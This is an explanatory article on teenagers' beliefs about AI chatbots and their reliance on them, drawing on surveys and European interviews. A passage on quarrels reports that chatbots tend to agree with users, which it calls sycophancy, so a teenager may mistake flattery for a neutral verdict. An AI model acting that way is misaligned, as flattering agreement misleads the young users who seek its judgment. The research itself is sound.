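# What Teenagers Believe About AI Chatbots and How It Affects Their Reliance on Them

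## Beliefs, trust and reliance: the terms and how they are measured

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, help with many kinds of tasks, from algebra to advice about a quarrel. Companion chatbots, such as the characters on Character.AI, are mainly for friendship, romance or role play. Teenagers use both kinds. In a 2025 survey of young people in Germany, 91 percent of respondents used at least one AI application, up from 62 percent the year before (Lampert and Thiel, 2026, *He Just Does Everything Right. He's Simply Smart*).

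Teenagers' ideas about what a chatbot is affect how they treat it. A pupil who thinks of it as an encyclopedia has little reason to check its answers, and one who thinks of it as a friend has some reason to confide in it. Psychologists call such an idea a mental model. It includes what a person thinks a system is, how it works and what it will do, and the person uses it to decide how to act towards the system.

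In one of the 15 German interviews that Lampert and Thiel describe, 16-year-old Nayla said that AI "just understands you better" and "will never judge you". Her statements form a small mental model, with a claim about what the system is (something that understands), a prediction about what it will do, and a reason to act, since people tend to open up to a listener who won't judge them. Roxy, 13, saw AI differently, saying that "it doesn't have feelings" and "doesn't even have a face." The interviewees mostly used the same product, ChatGPT.

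### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Further training, partly on people's ratings of sample replies, teaches the model to answer questions in a helpful tone. When a teenager types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the conversation and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), researchers read families a script saying that ChatGPT works by "guessing word-by-word from a huge amount of information". "Guessing" slightly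 understates the process, because a model has to absorb a great deal about language and the world to guess well. Many chatbots can also search the web and add the pages they find to the text from which the model continues.

So the model contains no list of correct answers. It produces false sentences through the same calculation as true ones, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that both appear in the same fluent and often confident language. The same calculation produces sentences such as "I'm always here to listen", which on their own are no evidence that anyone is listening.

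### Four kinds of belief

Four kinds of belief are relevant to how a teenager uses a chatbot: beliefs about where its answers come from, how accurate they are, whether it has feelings or cares about the user, and who can see the conversation.

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of chatbot users in general, not teenagers, gives the clearest breakdown of where people think a chatbot's answers come from. Eight participants pictured a "super searcher" that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six described a "stochastic parrot", a nickname for a system that strings words together by probability. Four saw it as closer to magic, where a message goes in and an answer comes out. Schoolchildren in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) likewise compared ChatGPT to Google or to "an advanced Alexa", and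 some also likened it to a pocket calculator. One reasoned that calculators have handled big numbers for years, so ChatGPT had probably got the sum right, which would make sense if ChatGPT worked like a calculator. Another was shocked when it got a mathematics question wrong. Psychologists call such a mix of partly inconsistent ideas a pastiche model.

People can keep believing a chatbot is accurate even after seeing it make errors. The Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) had encountered fabricated information and faulty logic, yet many blamed the way they had asked and rephrased the question. How people interpret a mistake also depends on their background knowledge. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates, cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which users with computing experience treated a nonsensical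 reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the machine had acted on its own and found the reply uncanny.

People's beliefs about whether a chatbot has feelings or cares often don't fit a yes-or-no answer. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who sought emotional support from generative AI (not specifically teenagers), participants felt they were chatting with a friend while knowing they were using an information-processing system. The researchers labelled these "artificial humans" models. A survey item that asks only "does it have feelings?" would record what participants knew but not their sense of chatting with a friend.

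Beliefs about who can see the conversation affect what a teenager is willing to type. Thiel, Lampert and Memis (2026) list the storage and further processing of chat histories among the worries in *Generative AI from the Perspective of Young People*, their account of the same German interviews. Some participants in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* thought developers used their words only as a signal of quality, while others thought developers used them as training material.

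A teenager can be right about one of these matters and wrong about another. Believing, as Roxy does, that the system has no feelings doesn't protect a teenager from a made-up date in a history answer. The beliefs may even change in opposite directions with age. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hoehl and colleagues in which older children were less inclined than younger ones to treat machines as human but more inclined to trust the information machines gave them.

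The method researchers use also affects what they learn. The workshop paper *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) lists interviews, thinking aloud, explaining the system to someone else, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting. Interviews show what teenagers can put into words, while prediction tests show what they expect by asking whether the chatbot will get a given question right. Multiple-choice items are quick but can be imprecise. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) had schoolchildren choose how a chatbot answers questions, and most picked "a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers". Every option except "not sure" was partly correct, so the item could show which description a child preferred but not whether the child was mistaken.

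### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Researchers usually define trust as the belief that a system will serve one's purpose despite uncertainty. Reliance is behavior, such as copying an answer or following advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on the distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, because people can trust a system without relying on it and rely on it without trusting it. A pupil can think highly of a chatbot and still write the essay alone, or doubt its answer and hand it in anyway because it is late at night. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Both trust and reliance differ from trustworthiness, which is how good the system really is.

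Reliance takes two forms. Reliance for answers means acting on a chatbot's information or advice, with or without checking it. Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort, closeness or help managing mood. Researchers can use questions with known correct answers to study reliance for answers, but not emotional reliance.

Where there is a key, researchers can define appropriate reliance: accepting the output when it is right, and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 20 homework questions, 16 rightly and 4 wrongly, and three invented pupils decide which answers to use. Ada accepts everything. Ben checks the answers that look odd to him, catches three of the four errors and throws out one good answer by mistake. Cleo rejects most of what she sees, and keeps four right answers and one wrong one. Two fractions describe each of them:

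- overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers given
- underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers given

| Pupil | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 16 of 20 |
| Ben | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 16 (6%) | 18 of 20 |
| Cleo | 1 of 4 (25%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 7 of 20 |

Ben and Cleo have the same overreliance score, so researchers need both fractions to tell them apart. Only Ben is distinguishing good answers from bad. Ada accepts 100 percent of both right and wrong answers, and Cleo accepts 25 percent of both. Yet Ben makes only two more sound decisions than Ada, because the chatbot is usually right and accepting its answers without checking usually works. With a more accurate chatbot, the gap would shrink further and Ada's habit would be even harder to notice.

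If all three were asked to rate their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, each could honestly circle 4: Ada because nothing has gone wrong that she knows of, Ben because it is right four times in five and he has a sense of which answers to check, and Cleo because she thinks it is good but wants to do her own work. A trust rating measures a general attitude, so it can't be converted into the two numbers in the table, which come from what a pupil did with particular answers. The gap between trust ratings and behaviour also appeared among the Chinese middle-school students, most of whom gave chatbots fairly high trust ratings but used them mainly as practical tools. Ozturk and colleagues also point out that most of the available trust scales were designed for adults.

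The two fractions don't show whether Ada already knew an answer she accepted, in which case the chatbot changed nothing. A stricter method has people answer first, then see the advice, then decide. Say Ada alone gets 12 of the 20 right: 10 that the chatbot also gets right and 2 that it gets wrong. On 6 questions she was wrong and the chatbot right, and she switches on all 6, so her "relative AI reliance" is 100 percent. On the 2 questions where she was right and the chatbot wrong, she switches both times, so her "relative self-reliance" is zero. Her mark still rises from 12 to 16. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice, but only 10 judged reliance in this relative way, while another 10 used the simpler idea of over- and underreliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay users or crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online.

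All these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. A six-sentence reply to a homework question may contain one false date, and the pupil may keep the argument, drop the date and ask two more questions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that accept-or-reject scoring fails in such cases. They propose planting errors in controlled studies, comparing a user's draft with the final text, and recording whether people open the sources.

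Researchers assess emotional reliance by the chatbot's place in a person's life, since there are no wrong answers to count. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* measured dependence as use of the chatbot to manage one's mood, distress when it was unavailable and difficulty cutting down. It treated dependence separately from how often people used the chatbot. This separation makes sense for teenagers too, because chatting daily is a habit, which becomes emotional overreliance when other parts of life suffer.

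### Why people see a mind in a chatbot

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. In the most widely used account, from 2007, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues traced it to three influences.

Three influences lead people to think of a chatbot as humanlike. The first is the knowledge they have available. People know a lot about humans from being human and little about most other things, so they reason about an unfamiliar agent by starting from a person and correcting as they learn more. Someone who has no idea how a language model works can't make those corrections, and a chatbot's fluent sentences immediately bring a human to mind. The second is the need to predict. Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a quick but rough way to anticipate what it will do, and people are more inclined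 to do this when its behaviour is puzzling. The third is the need for company, since people who lack human contact look for it elsewhere.

Evidence that a need for company leads people to anthropomorphize predates modern chatbots. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reviews studies in which people who felt disconnected from others saw their pets as more thoughtful and sympathetic, and in which inducing loneliness made participants more likely to report believing in agents such as God or angels. Reminding people of their own close relationships weakened the tendency to anthropomorphize. Some of these studies were experiments, so at least in those settings the loneliness came before the anthropomorphism. These findings don't show whether the effect extends to a machine that answers back.

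Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, give reasons to expect a stronger need for company in early adolescence. Young adolescents are acutely sensitive to what their peers think of them and to trouble with friends or family, and they are still learning to judge what other people think and feel. They also tend to know less about AI than older teenagers do, which is relevant to Epley's point about knowledge. The argument is plausible, but it draws on findings about adolescents in general and does not by itself show that loneliness makes a 13-year-old see more of a mind in a chatbot.

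### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose a survey finds that teenagers who think a chatbot cares about them also depend on it more for comfort. The belief may have come first, with teenagers who share Nayla's view confiding in the chatbot because they feel understood. Alternatively, the use may have come first, with teenagers starting out of boredom and coming to feel understood after months of late-night conversation. Loneliness and distress may also have caused both, by leading teenagers to the chatbot and making it seem like company. Some children interviewed by EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, described turning to chatbots when they were lonely or worried.

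These explanations call for different remedies. If beliefs cause reliance, then teaching teenagers that the chatbot has no feelings, or having the chatbot say so plainly, should reduce it. If use causes the beliefs, such lessons will do little until teenagers change how they use the chatbot. If loneliness causes both, teaching teenagers how language models work may not reduce their reliance at all.

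A pupil who believes a chatbot is accurate may not check its answers. But the belief can also result from not checking, since a pupil who skips it for lack of time will miss the errors and so come to think the chatbot is accurate. Weak knowledge of the subject could produce both the belief and the lack of checking, because it makes answers harder to check and more impressive.

A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these accounts. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* found repeated links between chatbot use or dependence and loneliness, social anxiety and depressive symptoms, but none of the one-off surveys could establish whether the distress came before the use. Surveying the same people twice can help establish which came first. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study by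 Huang and colleagues of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. That fits the distress explanation, but it doesn't show whether beliefs about chatbots mediate part of the effect. An experiment can go further by varying how a chatbot talks while everything about the teenager stays the same. Kim and colleagues did this with 284 families, but their study measured first impressions of a transcript, not dependence over months.

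The explanations can also combine. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* treats loneliness as a condition that may strengthen the link between seeing a companion chatbot as humanlike and depending on it. If so, the same belief could be harmless for a teenager with close friends but risky for one without them. To test this, researchers would have to measure beliefs, loneliness and reliance in the same teenagers more than once. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the field, describes long-term evidence on adolescents as "especially limited".

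## What large surveys ask teenagers about chatbots

An interview like Nayla's can show how one teenager reasons about a chatbot, and a survey can show how many others think the same way. But researchers have mostly used surveys to count what teenagers do with chatbots. In September and October 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 some questions about what they do with chatbots and some about what they think of them.

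### What teenagers use chatbots for

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey in which 64 percent of teenagers said they used chatbots. Fifty-seven percent had used one to search for information, 54 percent for schoolwork and 47 percent for fun. Personal uses were much less common. Sixteen percent had used one for casual conversation, and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

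These percentages are shares of all teenagers, including those who never use chatbots, so they make heavy use look rarer than it is among users. One in ten teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, which is nearly one in five of those who used chatbots for schoolwork at all. The question doesn't cover whether they checked the chatbot's answers, so it measures reliance on chatbots for answers but not overreliance.

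Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about their free time. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36 percent of the 9-year-olds and 73 percent of the 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Only 11 percent of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4 percent of all respondents named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without.

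Mann suggests that young people may see AI as a tool, like a word processor, which nobody is expected to love, or that they may feel torn about using it. The survey measured enjoyment, so "tool" is Mann's interpretation rather than a finding about beliefs. That explanation also doesn't fit well with a separate survey from the same nonprofit, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), conducted in March 2026 with 1,204 people aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 89 percent had used it for entertainment or "just for fun", slightly more than had used it for schoolwork.

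### What they believe about accuracy

Pew's questions about beliefs mostly concerned the future and teenagers' own skill with chatbots. Of all teenagers, 26 percent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 31 percent were somewhat confident, 7 percent had little or no confidence, and the rest didn't use them. Nearly all (95 percent) had heard at least a little about chatbots. These answers don't measure what teenagers know about chatbots, since even Ada, the invented pupil who accepts every answer, could truthfully say she was very confident.

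When asked about the next 20 years, 36 percent of the teenagers surveyed expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 15 percent for the worse. They were less optimistic about society, with 31 percent expecting a positive effect and 26 percent a negative one. Of those who expected harm to society, about a third mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity. One optimistic boy looked forward to "Answers to the hardest questions. No need for research!"

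Pew came closer to measuring beliefs about accuracy when it asked teenagers whether today's AI would do various jobs better or worse than people who do them for a living. McClain and colleagues report that 47 percent said AI would be worse at making hiring decisions and 15 percent said it would be better. For teaching a skill, the listed task closest to what many teenagers already use chatbots for, 26 percent said worse and 34 percent said better. Teenagers' opinions of AI's competence vary by task, so a single trust rating could not capture them.

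The March survey tested beliefs more directly. Its respondents judged whether statements about AI were true or false:

| Statement | True | False | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots might use what you tell them to train or improve the AI | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| AI can tell true things from false things | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| AI is responsible for the things it says | 40% | 32% | 28% |

Common Sense Media scored "true" as the right answer to the first statement and "false" for the other two. Young people who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works did hardly better than the rest, and 37 percent of them gave the expected answer to the statement about telling true from false. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot, but no more likely to get the statements right. This is a reason not to treat Pew's question about confidence as a measure of understanding.

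The second statement is ambiguous, though, because "true" could mean that a chatbot can often identify a false claim when someone asks about it, or that it can do so reliably. A 15-year-old who has watched ChatGPT correct a mistake in an essay has some grounds for answering "true", but the chatbot can still produce a false claim in its next reply. Only a belief that it is reliable would justify skipping a check. The third statement is arguably a question about morality or law. The 42 percent probably includes some teenagers with a badly mistaken idea of a chatbot and others who interpreted the statement loosely.

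*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports on Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. Half did not trust information or advice from AI companions, 27 percent trusted it somewhat and 23 percent trusted it more than that, according to the California School Boards Association's summary, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were more likely to trust the advice than those aged 15 to 17. In research by Hoehl and colleagues, by contrast, older children were more trusting of information from machines than younger ones, although trusting a companion's advice is different from trusting a fact.

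A third way of asking produced much more positive answers. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 3,000 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds in each country called their chatbot "accurate". However, each teenager was rating a chatbot they used at least weekly, and people tend to stop using a product they think is wrong, which may have raised the ratings. Brazilian teenagers were the most positive about AI, yet half of them often or almost always checked a chatbot's information against other sources, compared with 26 percent of the more sceptical French teenagers.

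### Tool, friend or person

Robb and Mann also asked teenagers what they used companions as. The most common answer was a tool or program (46 percent). Thirty-three percent gave at least one social or relational use, and they could pick several: conversation or social practice (18 percent), emotional or mental health support (12 percent), role play (12 percent), a friend or best friend (9 percent) and romance or flirting (8 percent). Only the friend item comes close to measuring a belief about what the companion is, and it is ambiguous, because a teenager can use something "as a friend" without thinking that it is one.

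Bickham and colleagues asked about beliefs of this kind more directly. In the United States, 38 percent of teenagers agreed that a chatbot can serve as a friend, compared with 48 percent in Brazil and 21 percent in France. Among US teenagers, 46 percent said their chatbot seemed more machinelike and 40 percent said it seemed more humanlike. At least two-thirds of teenagers in every country surveyed called their chatbot "warm".

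In the United States, 46 percent of daily users agreed with the statement "I think of [chatbot] as a real person", with the name of their own chatbot filled in. It is unlikely that nearly half of them believe a human is typing. Agreeing could also mean that using the chatbot feels like chatting with a friend, as in *Generative Confidants*. A follow-up question about whether the chatbot has feelings could have distinguished between these two readings.

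### Why estimates of companionship differ

The share of young people who use AI for companionship ranges from about one in eight to nearly three in four, depending on the survey.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, all teenagers | Ever got emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, all teenagers | Ever had casual conversations | 16% |
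| Bickham and colleagues | US, 13–17, chatbot users | Frequently socialize with a chatbot | about 30% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17, AI users | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Ever used an "AI companion" | nearly 75% |

The definition of AI companions explains much of the top figure. Robb and Mann's survey described them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), that could include ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI and Replika. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) says the definition separates companions from AI assistants and homework tools. Both accounts can be right, because the same product could fall on either side depending on how the teenager saw it. If two girls sent ChatGPT identical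 messages, only the one who thought of it as a digital friend would count as a companion user, so answers about use depended partly on belief. Many respondents seem to have interpreted the definition loosely and had an ordinary chatbot in mind, since 46 percent called their companion a tool.

Question wording affects survey results even when respondents have the same product in mind. In the March 2026 survey, 39 percent of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 48 percent of those aged 16 and 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. That is roughly 35 and 44 percent of everyone in those age groups, or at least about three times Pew's 12 percent. Growth in use over the five months between the surveys can't easily explain the gap, since about three in ten teenagers were daily users in both. A more likely reason is that asking ChatGPT how to word an apology to a friend counts as discussing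 a personal problem, but few teenagers would call it getting emotional support. Common Sense Media also included answers as infrequent as "less than once a month", and teenagers who chose that one made up 14 of the 37 percentage points in its overall figure.

Many of the same respondents had talked to a chatbot about a bad day at least once, but few preferred chatbots to people for personal matters. Asked whom they would turn to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56 percent of all the 9- to 17-year-olds chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. For schoolwork, 23 percent chose a chatbot.

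How teenagers are recruited probably affects the results too. Pew reached them through parents who belonged to a standing survey panel. Common Sense Media did the same in March 2026, and parents had to agree before a child could take part. Parents who disapprove of chatbots may refuse, and teenagers who answer with a parent nearby may leave out conversations they want to keep private. The Digital Wellness Lab used a commercial network of people who had signed up to hear about surveys, and its US participants consented for themselves. About three in ten of them *frequently* socialized with a chatbot, while in Pew's survey, finished a few weeks earlier, only about a quarter of chatbot users had *ever* had a casual conversation with one.

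Parents explain only part of that difference, because people who join survey networks may also spend more time online. Teenagers recruited through their parents also still report some chatbot use. In Pew's survey, 64 percent said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents thought their teenager did. Robb and Mann's sample mixed the two approaches, with 719 interviews from a panel chosen by random sampling and 341 from one that was not, according to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

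The age range of a survey also affects its figures. Among AI users aged 9 to 12, 29 percent had discussed feelings or problems with AI, so including them lowers the average. The November 2026 study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab covered an older group of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22, many of them adults, in 16 countries, according to *Исследование* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent of them used AI as a companion. The same share of US teenagers had social or relational uses in Robb and Mann's survey, but the match means little because the two surveys covered different ages and countries and used different questions.

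Friendship was the main subject of the Gallup study. *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, Gallup's launch page, describes AI companionship as an emerging part of young people's social lives, alongside online and in-person friends. Respondents with an AI companion rated the quality of the relationship. Almost half of those in Australia rated it high, compared with 12 percent in Poland, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common. The researchers warned against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, because people may expect different things of each. Respondents may rate a chatbot highly simply because it replies quickly and stays pleasant.

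People who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that their findings could not show which led to the other, or whether something else explained both.

### Do the same teenagers hold the belief and rely on the chatbot?

To learn whether a belief goes with reliance, researchers need to compare the same people's answers about each. Pew published a related comparison, but it was about a belief concerning classmates rather than chatbots. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76 percent thought cheating with them happened regularly at their school, compared with 59 percent of all teenagers.

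Common Sense Media came closest in March 2026. AI users said whether they agreed that "Sometimes I feel that AI understands me better than most people do." Among those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 25 percent agreed. Among those who never had, 3 percent did. Converted to a group of 100 young AI users, the percentages look like this:

| | Agree that AI understands them better | Do not agree | Total |
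|---|---|---|---|
| Have discussed feelings with AI | 9 | 28 | 37 |
| Never have | 2 | 61 | 63 |

Nine of the 11 young people who feel better understood by AI have confided in it, compared with 28 of the other 89. But those 28 are most of the 37 who have confided in AI, so many must have other reasons, such as convenience or not wanting to bother anyone.

The table can't show which came first, and trouble making friends could contribute to both. Among young people who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 22 percent felt that AI understood them better than most people, compared with 8 percent of those who had no trouble. They were also more likely to discuss feelings with it (48 percent compared with 31 percent). Trouble making friends could even lead someone to agree with the first statement without any belief about AI, because the statement compares AI with people. A boy who feels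 that nobody at school understands him might agree with it while thinking poorly of ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media also counted agreement with this statement as one of three signs of "AI dependency", along with finding homework difficult without AI and expecting a month without AI to be hard. It found that 29 percent of AI users showed at least one sign. The score can describe how common these signs are, but it can't test whether feeling understood leads to dependence, because anyone who feels understood already shows one of the signs.

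Bickham and colleagues measured belief and reliance separately but compared each only with how often teenagers used chatbots. Among US daily users, 46 percent thought of their chatbot as a real person and 49 percent felt the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions. Among less frequent users, both figures were 18 percent. The published percentages don't show whether the daily users who saw the chatbot as a person were the same ones who felt the need to consult it. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, but because 46 and 49 add up to only 95, they could in principle have no members in common.

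Bickham and colleagues suggest that teenagers may move from looking things up to more personal uses as they gain experience with chatbots. But in their results, Brazilian teenagers were at least as likely as Americans to socialize with chatbots, even though many of the Brazilians had started using them within the previous six months, far more recently than most of the Americans. Attitudes to technology in each country may matter more than experience.

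No published comparison shows how young people's beliefs about chatbots relate to their reliance on chatbots' answers, but Common Sense Media has most of the data needed to make one. It asked the same young people whether AI can tell true from false and whether they usually try to solve a question themselves before using AI. Overall, 77 percent of AI users said they usually try first, compared with 65 percent of daily users. Comparing each person's answers to the two questions would give a first, rough indication of whether young people who overestimate a chatbot are quicker to rely on it.

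## European teenagers on why they trust a chatbot

For a February 2026 report, the research network EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries between April and November 2025. It also interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries, for 45 to 80 minutes each. All the interviewees had used generative AI at least occasionally. Nearly all knew ChatGPT, and most used free versions.

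In the survey, 72 percent had used generative AI in the past month. Schoolwork was the most common purpose, with 33 percent having used it to write essays or stories for school and 35 percent to summarize or explain a longer text. A pupil who asks a chatbot to summarize a long text can't judge the summary without reading the original, so her trust in it depends largely on what she thinks the chatbot does with the text.

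### Where the answers are supposed to come from

A 17-year-old Latvian girl compared AI with Wikipedia, which she thought had "quite a lot of false content." She said AI "tries to verify the information and give the correct answer." Giulia, 16, from Italy, thought a person might stop at the first or second link, whereas ChatGPT "analyses all of them, from the first to the last."

Neither account is true of chatbots in general. A chatbot that works only from its training doesn't open any links. One that searches the web reads some pages, but it can choose poor ones or misreport them. Some newer chatbots compare many sources when a user asks for research, though even they don't read everything, so Giulia's account fits them better than it fits the free ChatGPT of early 2025.

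A teenager who trusts a chatbot may think it has already compared the sources. Maya, 17, from Austria, used AI for a presentation because otherwise she would have had to visit five websites and compare them. Serena, 17, from Italy, called ChatGPT "basically my new Google." But Google's results show where each page comes from, and a reader who opens two may find disagreements that a chatbot's single fluent answer can hide.

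The Latvian girl's comparison with Wikipedia is partly true at best. Wikipedia articles contain mistakes, and a chatbot can be right where an article is wrong. But language models learn from internet text, including Wikipedia, so a chatbot is hardly an independent check on it. Wikipedia also gives footnotes that a doubtful reader can follow, so its claims are often easier to check than those of the chatbot she preferred.

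Other interviewees had a better idea of the process. Liv, 14, from Germany, suspected that ChatGPT took everything from "let's say, two sources" and wanted it to compare more. The project's Czech national report, *Generative artificial intelligence through the eyes of Czech children and adolescents* (Jaron Bedrosova, Dvorak and colleagues, 2026), quotes Radoslav, 13. He knew of a button that makes ChatGPT search the web "so it doesn't make things up", and had noticed that it sometimes failed to find the right information even then.

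"ChatGPT always provides correct answers," said Magdalena, 17, from Austria. That is false, and believing it gives her no reason to check the answers. Emily, 13, from the UK, said ChatGPT gives "the right answer most of the time" and that she works the problem out herself when it doesn't. Her belief is true and leads to nearly appropriate reliance, provided she notices the errors.

Zdislava, 15, one of the Czech interviewees, said that when she asks about something she knows nothing about, she can't tell whether the answer is right or wrong, but "I kind of assume that it gives the correct answer". She understands quite well that she can't judge these answers and trusts the chatbot anyway, so she needs a practical way to check them rather than a teacher to correct a mistaken belief about links or verification.

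### Objective, discreet and as ordinary as a pen

Teenagers also ask chatbots about their quarrels. Kathy, 17, from Malta, would ask AI after an argument whether she was seeing things the wrong way, because it can offer "more of a bystander perspective". Carol, 14, from Spain, uses ChatGPT when she wants "an objective point of view". She also asks real people, since she isn't sure that ChatGPT "thinks a lot".

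They are partly right, because a chatbot has no friendship to protect and no history with either side. However, it has only Kathy's version of events, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Francesco, 17, from Italy, had noticed that "it never really pushes back". Kathy could therefore mistake agreement for a neutral verdict. Carol also asks other people, which gives her some protection even if she thinks the chatbot is objective.

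Some teenagers are also drawn to the secrecy. Marika, 16, from Poland, found it easier to confide in "something that's not alive rather than to a real person." Sara, from Italy, tells the chatbot the names of the people involved to make the situation clearer, and is comforted that "it can't throw it back in your face."

Both girls are right that ChatGPT won't gossip at school. But their messages go to a company, which may keep them and, depending on its rules and the user's settings, train new models on them. Sara's belief leads her to share her friends' names along with her own troubles. Amelia, 14, from the UK, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact: "It's a computer, like all the data is stored." Reminding Marika that a chatbot isn't alive wouldn't make her more careful, because that is why she confides in it.

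General suspicion of technology companies may not help much either. In September 2026, EU Kids Online published a larger comparative study of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. Only 30 percent trusted companies to protect their privacy, and 39 percent did not believe companies kept their online behavior and preferences safe, according to IRTIS's *Hateful comments, losing control over AI and data privacy*, a press release from the Czech team's research group. Those questions were about companies in general, so teenagers could distrust social media firms and still believe that their ChatGPT conversations stay private. Others see the risk and confide in chatbots anyway. Samuel, 17, from Portugal, had opened up to AI and wished he could mark a message as personal so that nobody else could access it.

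Sam, 14, from the UK, described AI in much less intimate terms, as "just another tool", "like a pen". As he suggests, AI is a product people use for a purpose, but unlike a pen, it contributes to the writing and can get facts wrong. For Sam, the comparison makes using AI unremarkable ("nobody really cares about it"). It could also suggest that there is nothing to check, but Sam does check, for a reason unrelated to the comparison.

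### What an error changes

Sam once had trouble with an answer in maths, which he called a "little blip". "If I didn't have that, I probably would continue trusting it", he said. EU Kids Online found the same pattern more widely. Trust looked like ordinary use and became visible mainly when a contradictory, inaccurate or implausible answer disturbed it.

Giulia also caught ChatGPT making a mistake in maths. It reasoned correctly through an exercise but got the calculation wrong, then repeated the mistake after she told it what the answer should be. "I always check," she now says. The experience taught her to doubt its arithmetic, but it apparently didn't change her belief that ChatGPT analyses every link when it does research.

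She could catch the mistake because she knew what the result should be. Zdislava is asking about a subject that is new to her, so she can't check the answer that way. Teenagers are most likely to find errors in subjects they already know something about, so they can go on trusting a chatbot longest in the subjects they know least about.

Teenagers respond to chatbot errors in different ways. Callum, 16, from the UK, compares answers with other websites and sometimes finds that they differ. Miryam, 15, from Norway, had seen ChatGPT get facts wrong, such as when the constitution was agreed, and now goes to a website she considers reliable. Leo, 15, also from the UK, skims an answer for a fact he already knows and, if it is wrong, redoes the whole thing. This check is quick, but it can miss errors in the facts he doesn't know.

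Some teenagers stop using chatbots for certain tasks. Michael, 15, from Austria, got a wrong result in a maths assignment and decided to work alone or ask someone for help. Like Cleo, the invented pupil who rejects most of what she sees, he avoids wrong answers but may also miss many right ones. Maya is more selective. She doesn't trust AI with calculations in measurement technology but has found it helpful for a presentation.

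Many interviewees had also noticed more mistakes in their national language than in English. Nils, 17, from Estonia, usually starts in Estonian and switches to English if the answer isn't what he expected. This belief about accuracy is useful, but teenagers with weak English can't do much with it. Michal, 14, from the Czech Republic, mostly uses Czech because his English is weak.

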